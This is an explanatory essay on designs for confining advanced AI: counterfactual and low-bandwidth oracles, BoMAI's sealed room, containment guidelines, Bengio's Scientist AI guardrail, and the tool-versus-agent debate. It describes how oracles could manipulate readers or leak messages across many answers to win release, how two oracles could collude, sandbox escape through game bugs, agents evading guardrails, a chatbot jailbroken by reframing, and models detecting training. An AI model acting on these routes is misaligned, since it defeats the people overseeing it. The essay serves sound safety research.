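In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) addressed the oracle's motivation. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one message it could print would lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will print that message.

One remedy is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, which removes its incentive to influence the reader. This also removes its incentive to answer correctly, so the answers would be worthless.

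The counterfactual oracle solves this by chance. In most episodes, the oracle gives its answer, gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. In a few randomly chosen episodes nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an erasure, and write the reward as

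R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity being predicted, such as a company's share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster gives the true expected value of F. A common one is −(F − o)². Suppose F will be 40 or 60 with equal probability. The honest answer, 50, scores −100 either way, while an answer of 60 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, for an average of −200.

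If ε is the probability of an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

ε × (expected score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − ε) × 0.

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, even if the answer would persuade them to release it. When nobody reads the answer, the automatic system scores it as a forecast, and a message written to persuade readers would score terribly. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will ever see the answer.

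The argument holds only if the oracle expects exactly zero reward when people read its answer. When erasures are rare, even a small chance of reward can make manipulation worthwhile. Suppose an honest forecast scores one unit better than a manipulative message in hidden episodes, and ε is 1%. Honesty is then worth 0.01 units on average. If the oracle saw even a 2% chance that its readers would find some way to give it one unit of reward afterwards, manipulation would be worth about 0.02 units, more than honesty. Armstrong and O'Rourke do say that nobody must be able to manipulate the automatic scoring system, which is a strict condition when erasures are rare.

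The design also forbids the owner from asking a second oracle the same question when an erasure hides the first one's answer, a rule that would annoy customers. Without the rule, the first oracle might foresee this and base its forecast on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so the forecast would again depend on how readers react.

### What the forecast is a forecast of

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong once people see it and react. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. When the public saw it, investors and consumers reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would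 have earned 6 with its forecast hidden earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the public saw a forecast of 6.

As the network trained, its error in the hidden episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the public ones because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then earned 7.8.

The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy to remove a forecaster's power to change the outcome through its forecast. An ordinary forecaster, rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, would look for a number that comes true once people have heard it. For this company that number is 10.5, since 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would also have raised the company's profit by three-quarters.

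For many purposes the customer loses nothing. A city preparing for a flood, for example, wants to know how many people will drown if nobody acts on the forecast, so that it can act. Customers lose more when they have come to rely on the oracle. If the operators of an electricity grid plan every day around its demand forecasts, they may make mistakes on a day when an erasure leaves them without one. The oracle's answers describe days like that, so as the service becomes more useful and people rely on it more, its forecasts become a poorer guide to the normal days on which people use them.

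The owner must also be able to score a hidden answer automatically. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and feeds the result to the scoring system. The owner would have to pay for these trials without having seen the forecasts.

### Hiding one answer in a hundred

Suppose a company asks an oracle 200 questions a day, each in its own episode, and each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden. The company loses two answers a day on average. That loss is small, but the oracle learns only from the hidden, scored episodes, and there are about 730 of them a year. If it needed 10,000 to become good at a new kind of question (a made-up figure, but a modest one for machine learning), it would take nearly 14 years.

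| Chance of hiding | Answers people read per day | Scored episodes per day | Time to 10,000 scored episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 2 | 5,000 days |
| 10% | 180 | 20 | 500 days |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 days |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 50 days |

A sensible owner would start with an erasure rate of 100%, sell nothing for 50 days, and lower the rate once the forecasts were good. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow several questions in one episode, which helps because a single erasure then yields a score for each question. With 50 questions in each of the 200 episodes, two erasures a day would produce 100 scored answers.

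Whatever the rate, a forecast cannot be scored until its outcome is known, so a forecast of a bridge's condition in 2050 has to wait until 2050. The automatic system must stay secure until then, and the owner learns almost nothing about the oracle's skill in the meantime. The design therefore suits short-term forecasts of things that people already measure, such as prices, sales, weather and hospital admissions. These forecasts are worth a lot of money, and selling them would require no network connection except a one-way data feed.

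### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a fixed list of answers that its owners wrote and believe to be safe. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no", and either word seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle.

An answer chosen from a list of n options carries at most log2(n) bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a list of 1,000 options, that is just under 10 bits. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits to store at eight bits a character, so the oracle would need about 2,400 answers to spell out one page.

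A limit of 10 bits per answer is less reassuring if the oracle is in regular use. At 200 questions a day, it allows 2,000 bits a day, or about 91 kilobytes a year, which is enough for a long letter. Even yes-or-no answers would allow about 9 kilobytes a year. An oracle that planned across many answers might therefore give individually harmless ones that together formed a harmful message. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rorke require that the reward cover a single episode, which ends after the oracle is rewarded for one answer, so that nothing that happens later can increase its reward.

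Their example of a question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The list contains the companies, and the reward is

R(o) = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where r is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. The winner pays 1 and the worst performer pays 0. With 1,000 companies, the tenth-best pays about 0.99.

Because people see this answer before the week is over, the oracle could benefit from causing the outcome it predicts. If investors rush to buy whatever it names, it can name almost anything and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is still the best after people have heard it. Asking which of a thousand sealed samples contains lead is fine, because the answer can't change what is in the samples. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

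The design can handle some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't, because people can act on the answer and then judge the results. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of many research projects to fund. If it funds only the oracle's choice, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. The judgement can be entirely subjective. The drawback is that the foundation spends half its money on the random project and has to wait until both have finished.

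A ten-bit answer from an oracle can be very valuable. Ten bits are enough to identify one molecule out of 1,000, and a drug company with that many candidates and money to test only one would pay a great deal to know which will work. But the company's chemists still have to come up with the candidates, because the oracle only chooses among them. If all the candidates are bad, the oracle can only pick the least bad one.

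An owner might try to get a new design out of an oracle piece by piece. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a small version of this, in which an owner believes that 5 bits is the longest safe message but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. He asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if he can confirm that the first half is right, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If he can judge the answer only as a whole, the two oracles can each deliver half of a dangerous message, and both are rewarded when the message gets them released.

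Most designs can't be checked a few bits at a time. Nobody can confirm that the first 10 bits of an engine blueprint are correct before seeing the remaining thousands. Code, essays and business strategies, which people pay AI companies for, have the same problem. A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but its owner would need to score a hidden blueprint without anybody looking at it. That would require an automatic factory that builds and tests whatever the oracle has drawn, which would give the oracle a much larger channel for affecting the world than a human reader would.

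Both designs fail on long plans because the episode has to last until someone can score the answer. A question about how to run a company for ten years would need a ten-year episode. During that decade, outside events could affect a low-bandwidth oracle's reward, which the short episode was supposed to prevent.

### The operator in the sealed room

A third design lets the system write freely and argue with a person at length. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes this design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It learns by reinforcement and is "myopic" because it chooses actions to get the most reward in the current episode, ignoring any reward after that.

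BoMAI runs on a computer with no outside connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is zero. If the operator left after step 60 of a 100-step episode, the system would lose any reward it could have received in the last 40 steps.

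Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after he has left, when it has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Money, followers or copies of itself elsewhere would therefore earn it nothing, even if it were clever enough to get them. The confined machine that Wales's visitor sat with might have had plans for what he would do when he got home, but BoMAI would have no use for such plans.

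Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument themselves. BoMAI has to learn how its reward comes about, and it might conclude that its reward is a number in the computer's memory. It might also conclude that a misled operator could later set off something outside that changes this number, which would make an outside accomplice worth having after all. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, nothing in BoMAI's experience would contradict this theory.

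BoMAI is biased towards simpler models of the world. A model that predicts BoMAI's rewards by following events outside the room during an episode needs more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. BoMAI gives each model an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

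Cohen and colleagues then prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. As indirect evidence, they report that memory use rose with the size of the game's environment among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard of game-playing AI. This evidence is far from a test of the assumption on a system that models people.

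The guarantee holds only "eventually", so it also doesn't cover BoMAI's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that BoMAI would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything there.

Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. They offer it as a theoretical model for later, practical systems. While the system learns, a human mentor has to choose its actions in some episodes, though less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit the system earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

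Even if someone built a practical version, a room used for two-hour sessions could hold only four in an eight-hour day. A company with a million conversations a day would need 250,000 rooms, each with an operator who couldn't take phone calls. That rules out a mass product, though a government or drug company with a few very valuable questions might still want a room.

The sealed room also rules out experiments, because the operator has to give the reward before he leaves and so can't send a formula to a laboratory and wait for the result. Cohen and colleagues admit that BoMAI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and is correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest that when a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team should enter the room with a new proposal and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it. They regard this kind of deception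 as tolerable because it is not part of a bid for power, which leaves people free to tinker. But if the formula were for a drug, patients could be harmed before anyone discovered the error.

BoMAI is a thorough answer to the argument about escape, but it barely addresses Feynman's. Operators would still leave the room with stock tips and cures, and an owner who gave in to the demand for more would remove the sealed door that the proof depends on.

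### Containers that researchers would put up with

Confinement usually inconveniences researchers first. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy started from this problem in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most mental work. They thought existing proposals for containing a superintelligent AGI seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects", and asked whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk.

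"The AGI Containment Problem" has a narrower purpose than Armstrong's work, which is to design a container for testing. Developers need to know what a new system can do and what its goals are before they use it, but the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. The paper gives the example of a program that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable program might use such bugs to break out of the game, and then look for others to break out of the software that runs it, because each escape allowed a higher score.

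Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the system or its development, and heavy ones severely hinder performance, development or usefulness. Keeping an off switch within reach adds almost no burden. At the other extreme, they put restricting the output to a few multiple-choice questions, which would stop the system from persuading people to release it but would "severely hamper" its usefulness. This restriction is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle.

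To some researchers, light containment seemed sufficient for the AI research of 2016, and anything heavier seemed unlikely to be adopted. They thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself, but they did not say who would pay for heavier containment. Such a system would presumably be worth far more, so each month of delay would cost more.

Even an air gap, the most familiar heavy precaution, tends to fail because developers who can't easily move files in and out may make an unofficial connection to get around a technical problem. An air gap also doesn't prevent other problems, such as the system altering its test results or hiding something in the hardware between tests.

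Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) returned to this danger in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They feared a container that was secure but unusable. They thought it would be worse if the container worked up to a point, after which a researcher would break something essential to security to get on with the job. The likely causes they named were that the container doesn't work with researchers' tools or is too tedious to set up. The California camp officer who skipped the required counts is an ordinary example of such a lapse.

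Here, unlike in Feynman's story, the pressure from usefulness acts on individual engineers. An engineer with a deadline may open a channel without the owner or the board ever considering it, while the official policy stays as strict as before. A developer can reduce this risk by making its containers pleasant to use, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted container designers to work closely with AI researchers. They saw confinement as a temporary tool for developing systems that would be safe without it.

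### When the danger is the reader

All these designs guard against an AI with aims of its own. Suppose instead that the AI has no such aims and simply wants to help good people and not bad ones. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether such an AI could do both through answers alone.

In a test of an ordinary chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's latest model, refused to suggest strategies for making a co-worker unhappy. When the testers said instead that a co-worker might be trying to make them unhappy and asked which strategies to watch for, the model supplied a list that a bully could use just as well as a victim.

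Their formal model has three players. A defender and an attacker play a single game in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Both know the payoffs but can do only a limited amount of computation, and the attacker can do at least as much as the defender. The third player, an AI, has no such limit. It gives advice but can't tell who is asking, so both players get the same advice.

For example, a defender might have one guard for two buildings. She loses 3 if an attacker hits the west building while it is unguarded, 1 if he hits the east building while it is unguarded, and nothing if he hits a guarded building. Her best plan is to guard the west building at random three-quarters of the time, so that she loses 0.75 on average whichever building he attacks. If the attacker learns this plan, he can see that both buildings are worth attacking. His best plan makes her expected loss the same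 wherever she puts the guard. If he attacks the west building with probability q, this requires 3q = 1 − q, so q is one-quarter.

Anyone can solve this for two buildings. With thousands of options, finding either plan from scratch may be too hard for both players. But once the attacker has the defender's plan, he can find his own by solving a set of simultaneous equations, which is a much easier kind of problem. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this holds in almost all such games. It follows that three things can't all be true:

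1. The AI always tells the defender enough to find her best plan.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still doesn't learn enough to find his.
3. The AI gives both of them the same advice.

The result depends on how hard the first step is. In the main version, this step belongs to a class of problems that ordinary computers solve routinely, but that probably can't be sped up much by splitting the work among many processors. That limit is an unproven conjecture, and attackers with a little patience could do the computation on an ordinary computer without an AI. Mattsson and colleagues' second example uses a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution, and the same conflict appears there.

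A more important limit is that the theorem concerns perfect help, so it doesn't show that an AI must give up much usefulness to be harmless. Another of their results suggests that it may not have to. In a game with four equally likely situations, two favour the defender and two favour the attacker. The defender wins half the time whether the AI reveals nothing or everything. If the AI reveals the situation only when it favours her, she wins three-quarters of the time, and the attacker gains nothing from the advice. Choosing what to leave out can therefore help the customer more than full disclosure, although they note that the best policy can be very hard to compute.

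In other games the conflict is complete, because the AI can help the defender only if it knows who she is. Suppose she and another player each search one of two places for treasure, and they split it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each expects half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she expects three-quarters, but if it tells both players, she again expects only half.

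A helpful AI can harm the person it serves just by being available. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack. The defender then gets an AI that can prove to everyone when she is strong, and that always says whatever helps her most at that moment. It will speak up whenever she is strong, so the attacker can take its silence as proof that she is weak and launch a major attack. Her average result falls from 2 to −3.5. A binding promise of silence would prevent this, but an AI whose job is to be helpful in each conversation can't make one.

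Most requests to an AI involve no attacker. Someone who asks for help with a tax return, for example, does not gain from another person's loss. A model of attackers and defenders fits best where the same knowledge helps both sides, as with software flaws. People are also most inclined to confine an AI in those cases.

Mattsson and colleagues discuss two safeguards against misuse. The first is to find out who is asking, by vetting users before they get access or by asking follow-up questions that a victim could answer more easily than a bully. An attacker can lie, and may behave well for months if the advice is valuable enough. The second is to deliberately give everyone imperfect advice. They point out that competition and market pressure discourage this, because honest customers get worse advice, and that companies train their models to satisfy requests. They think such a "safety tax" might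 be acceptable in favourable economic and political circumstances.

They also doubt that a capable oracle would stay confined or remain the only one. They ask why such a system would not act in the world directly or try to change its containment, and if one developer could build it, others presumably could too. Some researchers want to build an oracle anyway. Mattsson and colleagues single out the plan for Scientist AI, a system without goals that would explain data and answer questions.

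## Scientist AI, a current plan for a question-answering system

Scientist AI is a plan, led by the computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award co-winner Yoshua Bengio, to train a system that never acquires goals. Most other oracle designs start from a system that may have dangerous goals and try to make acting on them impossible or pointless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 as an alternative to the agents that leading AI companies were building. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

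The proposal treats agency as a matter of degree, with intelligence, goals, and affordances (the range of things a system can do) as its components. Confinement limits affordances. Scientist AI would have few of them because it would only answer questions, but the case for its safety rests mainly on its lack of goals.

### Explainer and Predictor

The system has two parts, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the Explainer and the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Explainer proposes explanations for data, and the Predictor gives the probability that an answer is true. As a simplified example, suppose somebody asks whether a drug works. The Explainer offers two explanations of the trial results, and the Predictor gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%. If the drug works with probability 90% under the first explanation and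 10% under the second, the overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The user can also read the explanations behind the number.

Bengio thinks ordinary language models pick up unwanted goals when they learn to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way, and again when developers reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI is meant to remove both sources.

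LawZero would relabel the training text to keep the model from imitating the people who wrote it. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with the source and date. Only proofs, program outputs and direct measurements are still stated as facts. The model learns to explain why people wrote what they did, and the possible explanations must always include the claim being true. A user can then ask about the claim stated as a fact and get an estimate of whether it is true, instead of what a person would probably reply. Bengio and colleagues specify what this relabelling must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm.

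The second safeguard is "consequence invariance". Training scores the model only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, never on what happens after people use its answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio said that without this safeguard, a system that wanted its future forecasts to be accurate might lie now to get more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict, for instance by getting rid of people.

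This rule would prevent a company selling the system from trying two versions on its customers and keeping the one they preferred, because that would be selecting a model for its effects.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its safety check, using it would raise the risk of some serious harm above a chosen limit. They prove that, under stated conditions, at any step of training

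probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into bands with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead a trillion, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

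Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many false safety judgements that fit together. If a plan needed 20 such errors, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. A single blind spot that caused all 20 would be far more likely, but they exclude honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. Both expectations rest on argument, since the paper is theoretical. They also acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words, so its explanations might be incomplete.

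### Three uses

Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI could help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely than agents could. Bengio considers it especially dangerous to let an untrusted AI design its successor, because the AI could plant back doors that nobody would notice.

The first and third uses put Scientist AI in competition with agents. It could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, but somebody else would have to run the experiment. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that his team will always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. It adds that a system cannot establish what causes what from data unless it can also act or make causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find: causes generally come before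 effects, and people are usually right when they describe causes. Bengio answers that the model can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. It would still depend on others to run the experiments it needed.

The second use, as a guardrail, avoids this competition. An agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the chance is too high. For the Predictor's own answers, the guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000 if the system stays silent and one in 100 if it answers, the odds rise about tenfold. A guardrail that tolerated only a doubling would withhold the answer.

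### An accessory for agents

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "the world is demanding and building" agents. He expects companies to accept an add-on more readily than a new way of training, because competing takes up most of their attention. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented Scientist AI as such an add-on, a system to watch, judge and block the models that its readers already run.

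This is a clever answer to the argument from usefulness, because customers keep their agents and so have little reason to demand that the Predictor do more than give probabilities. The developer also has a reason to pay for such a safeguard. In the cost model from the first section, cutting the yearly risk of a serious incident from 4% to 1% was worth up to $300 million a year to the developer.

However, the guardrail may be expensive to run. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that an equally capable guardrail would double the computing cost, and Bengio called that roughly right. Bengio said a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but he warned that an agent might outwit a less intelligent monitor. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the guardrail must be at least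 as smart as the agent. A developer that chose a cheaper guardrail might therefore get little protection from the agents that most need checking.

False alarms also cost money. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the guardrail stops 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It prevents nine harmful actions and interrupts about 10,000 harmless ones. Customers will complain about the interruptions, and the easiest remedy is to raise the risk threshold at which the guardrail intervenes. Bengio says society should choose that threshold, but the company selling the agents will choose it unless a law sets it. The Predictor is also supposed to be cautious when it is unsure, so it would probably block unfamiliar work most often, including some of the most valuable work. Even with no reason to campaign for the Predictor's release, Feynman's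 crowd would have good reason to campaign for a laxer threshold.

A guardrail for agents also assumes that somebody deploys them. Bengio and colleagues offered it as a pragmatic measure in case society builds highly capable agents despite the risks. Whether it helps depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have opened a channel anyway, a guardrail makes society safer. But suppose that in the cost model the risk is 6%, above the developer's limit of 5%, so the channel stays closed. If a guardrail then cuts the risk to 2%, the developer opens the channel. Society expects to lose $2 billion a year for a gain of $500 million, and would have been better off without the guardrail. Companies already sell agents, so the first case is probably more common, but the second could apply to models that a developer would otherwise have held back.

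Bengio also acknowledges that an agent trained against a guardrail will eventually find a way past it, much as users find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. This isn't possible when the guardrail is added to another company's agent. Bengio presents the guardrail as a way to gain time and says it isn't the full answer.

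### When a question-answerer acts

A short program can turn the Predictor into an agent. The program lists 20 possible actions and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal. It carries out the action most likely to succeed, adds the result to the next set of questions, and repeats. Over 500 rounds, the program pursues the user's goal, though the Predictor only gives 10,000 honest answers and need not have any goal of its own.

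Bengio and colleagues themselves described this conversion in 2025 and treated it as misuse by bad actors, which technical guardrails, security and law would have to prevent. But an ordinary company might make the same conversion because its customers want a system that can book flights as well as recommend them.

Commenters on the LessWrong post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mainly debated whether the danger lies in the model or in how people use it. Raymond D thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a player once somebody makes the moves it rates highest.

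Another participant, apparently one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a powerful agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, even if people try to prevent it, whereas an oracle chooses its answers for their truth, whatever people will do with them. On this view, acting on an oracle's answers does not by itself make it an agent in the worrying sense. The participant accepted that an oracle in a feedback loop could in principle become dangerous, as a system trained on long-term outcomes can, but thought that asking an oracle for a plan was much less worrying. Someone then asked about people who put the oracle's code directly into a robot.

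The reply works well when a person reads an answer and decides what to do. It works less well when a program runs in a loop and always takes the highest-scoring action, because searching many options tends to pick out the Predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and the search turns up 5,000 harmful plans, about five get through, and the program may choose one because it scores well on the user's goal. This can happen without any deception, even if the Predictor is as accurate as its makers hoped.

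Even publishing a forecast can be a kind of action, because it can affect what happens. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would have predicted a world in which it did not exist or had no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what will happen if people see a particular forecast. It can therefore find a number that will come true after people see it, such as 10.5 for Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company, and the code around it can publish that number. This recovers the accuracy that the counterfactual oracle gave up. But sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, as when voters back whichever candidate a trusted AI names. The code then chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, and whoever writes those criteria could in effect be choosing the winner of the election.

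### From oracle to agent

Bengio now proposes to turn the Predictor into an agent himself. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the next step after the guardrail is to ask the Predictor which actions would achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal. One network would serve as both agent and guardrail. It would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and its training would discourage the agent from relying on answers where the guardrail's estimates were uncertain. Bengio expects the mathematics for the Predictor to apply to this agent too. But the July 2026 paper covers only the Predictor and treats the safety of agents built on it as out of scope.

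Demand for agents seems to have influenced the plan before anyone had built the oracle. Wiblin wrote that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. That fits Feynman's argument, with two qualifications. First, Bengio had already spoken of a path towards safe agents in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, and he blames the confusion partly on how he presented the idea. Second, he says new mathematics has made him more confident. If the mathematics holds for agents, the change has a safety justification as well as a commercial one.

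### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published more theory than test results. Its research page includes a non-technical overview of the design and one set of experiments, which used other developers' models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish masking from noise. Developers have used masking during training, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. This matters for safety testing, but it does not show whether a Scientist AI would work.

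Bengio described two tests of the design. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would retrain a larger existing model with the new method, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The aim is to show that the method reduces deception without reducing ability. In early experiments, most of the open models scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, which makes ability harder to measure. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

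LawZero began with about $30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute, Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. By April 2026, Bengio put the philanthropic total at about US$35 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* gives a figure of $40 million but doesn't specify the currency, which may be Canadian dollars. The Gates Foundation has also made a grant, and the Canadian government has promised support, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, which doesn't give an amount for the federal support. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system.

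In the April interview, Bengio was confident that government money would soon bring the total into the hundreds of millions. He thought that would be enough for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero doesn't sell agents, so it loses no sales by working on an oracle first. Persuading a company or government to pay for the full version will be harder.

Wiblin asked why companies had not already invested in Scientist AI if, as Bengio believes, it might be more capable than their own models. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that they did not really understand his idea because he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics has been public since July 2026.

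## How ChatGPT went from a text window to an agent

The question of whether an AI that only advises can survive the demand for agents predates Scientist AI, and ChatGPT is its best-documented commercial test. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people could only type to it and read its replies. By the end of 2026, OpenAI was selling agents that use their owners' apps day and night.

### The case for tool AI

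The best-known argument for leaving actions to people came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he assessed the organisation that later became MIRI and criticised it for ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. An agent would also calculate which action best serves some aim, but it would then carry out that action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps and leave out the second. Karnofsky thought a general AI without the second step could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". He also thought people should expect advanced AI to work this way by default, because practically all existing software could.

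Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that the conventional wisdom was that letting a computer act in the world is extremely dangerous until one is very sure it will help, and that a programmer who ignored this to gain power would be acting out of "shortsighted greed". His remedy was security to stop such people. He did not discuss an ordinary company that adds one kind of action at a time because its customers will pay for it. But he allowed that a tool might gradually collect more of its own data, with people dropping particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. OpenAI later defended its approach in similar terms.

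Critics of tool AI answered that owners would always have reasons to let an adviser act. A trading program that waits for a person's approval loses money to one that does not. Armed forces want operators to supervise weapons and step in when something goes wrong, because giving each order takes too long. Someone who is dying or losing a war might rationally free a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue.

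*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an AI forum, argues that a tool's own advice could also lead people to turn it into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person owns, including the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act.

### Gwern's economic argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He made an economic argument and an argument about intelligence, which have different consequences for confinement.

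The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/f times as fast. For example, if a person checking a trading program takes half of the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process.

Suppose a person takes an hour to arrange a trip, with 40 minutes spent comparing flights and hotels and 20 spent filling in forms. A tool that does the comparison instantly still leaves 20 minutes of forms, so it can make the job at most three times as fast. An agent that also fills in the forms but needs two minutes of approvals makes the job 30 times as fast. As the AI gets better at its part, the person's part takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and an owner gains more by removing the person.

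Gwern also doubted that the person adds much safety. In "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves. He wrote that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games. People who approve hundreds of good suggestions also lose the skill to spot a bad one.

Gwern thought customers want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions would rather be at her destination without having driven. He accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow agents down or stop people from adopting them in some places, but he thought "the pressure will always be there".

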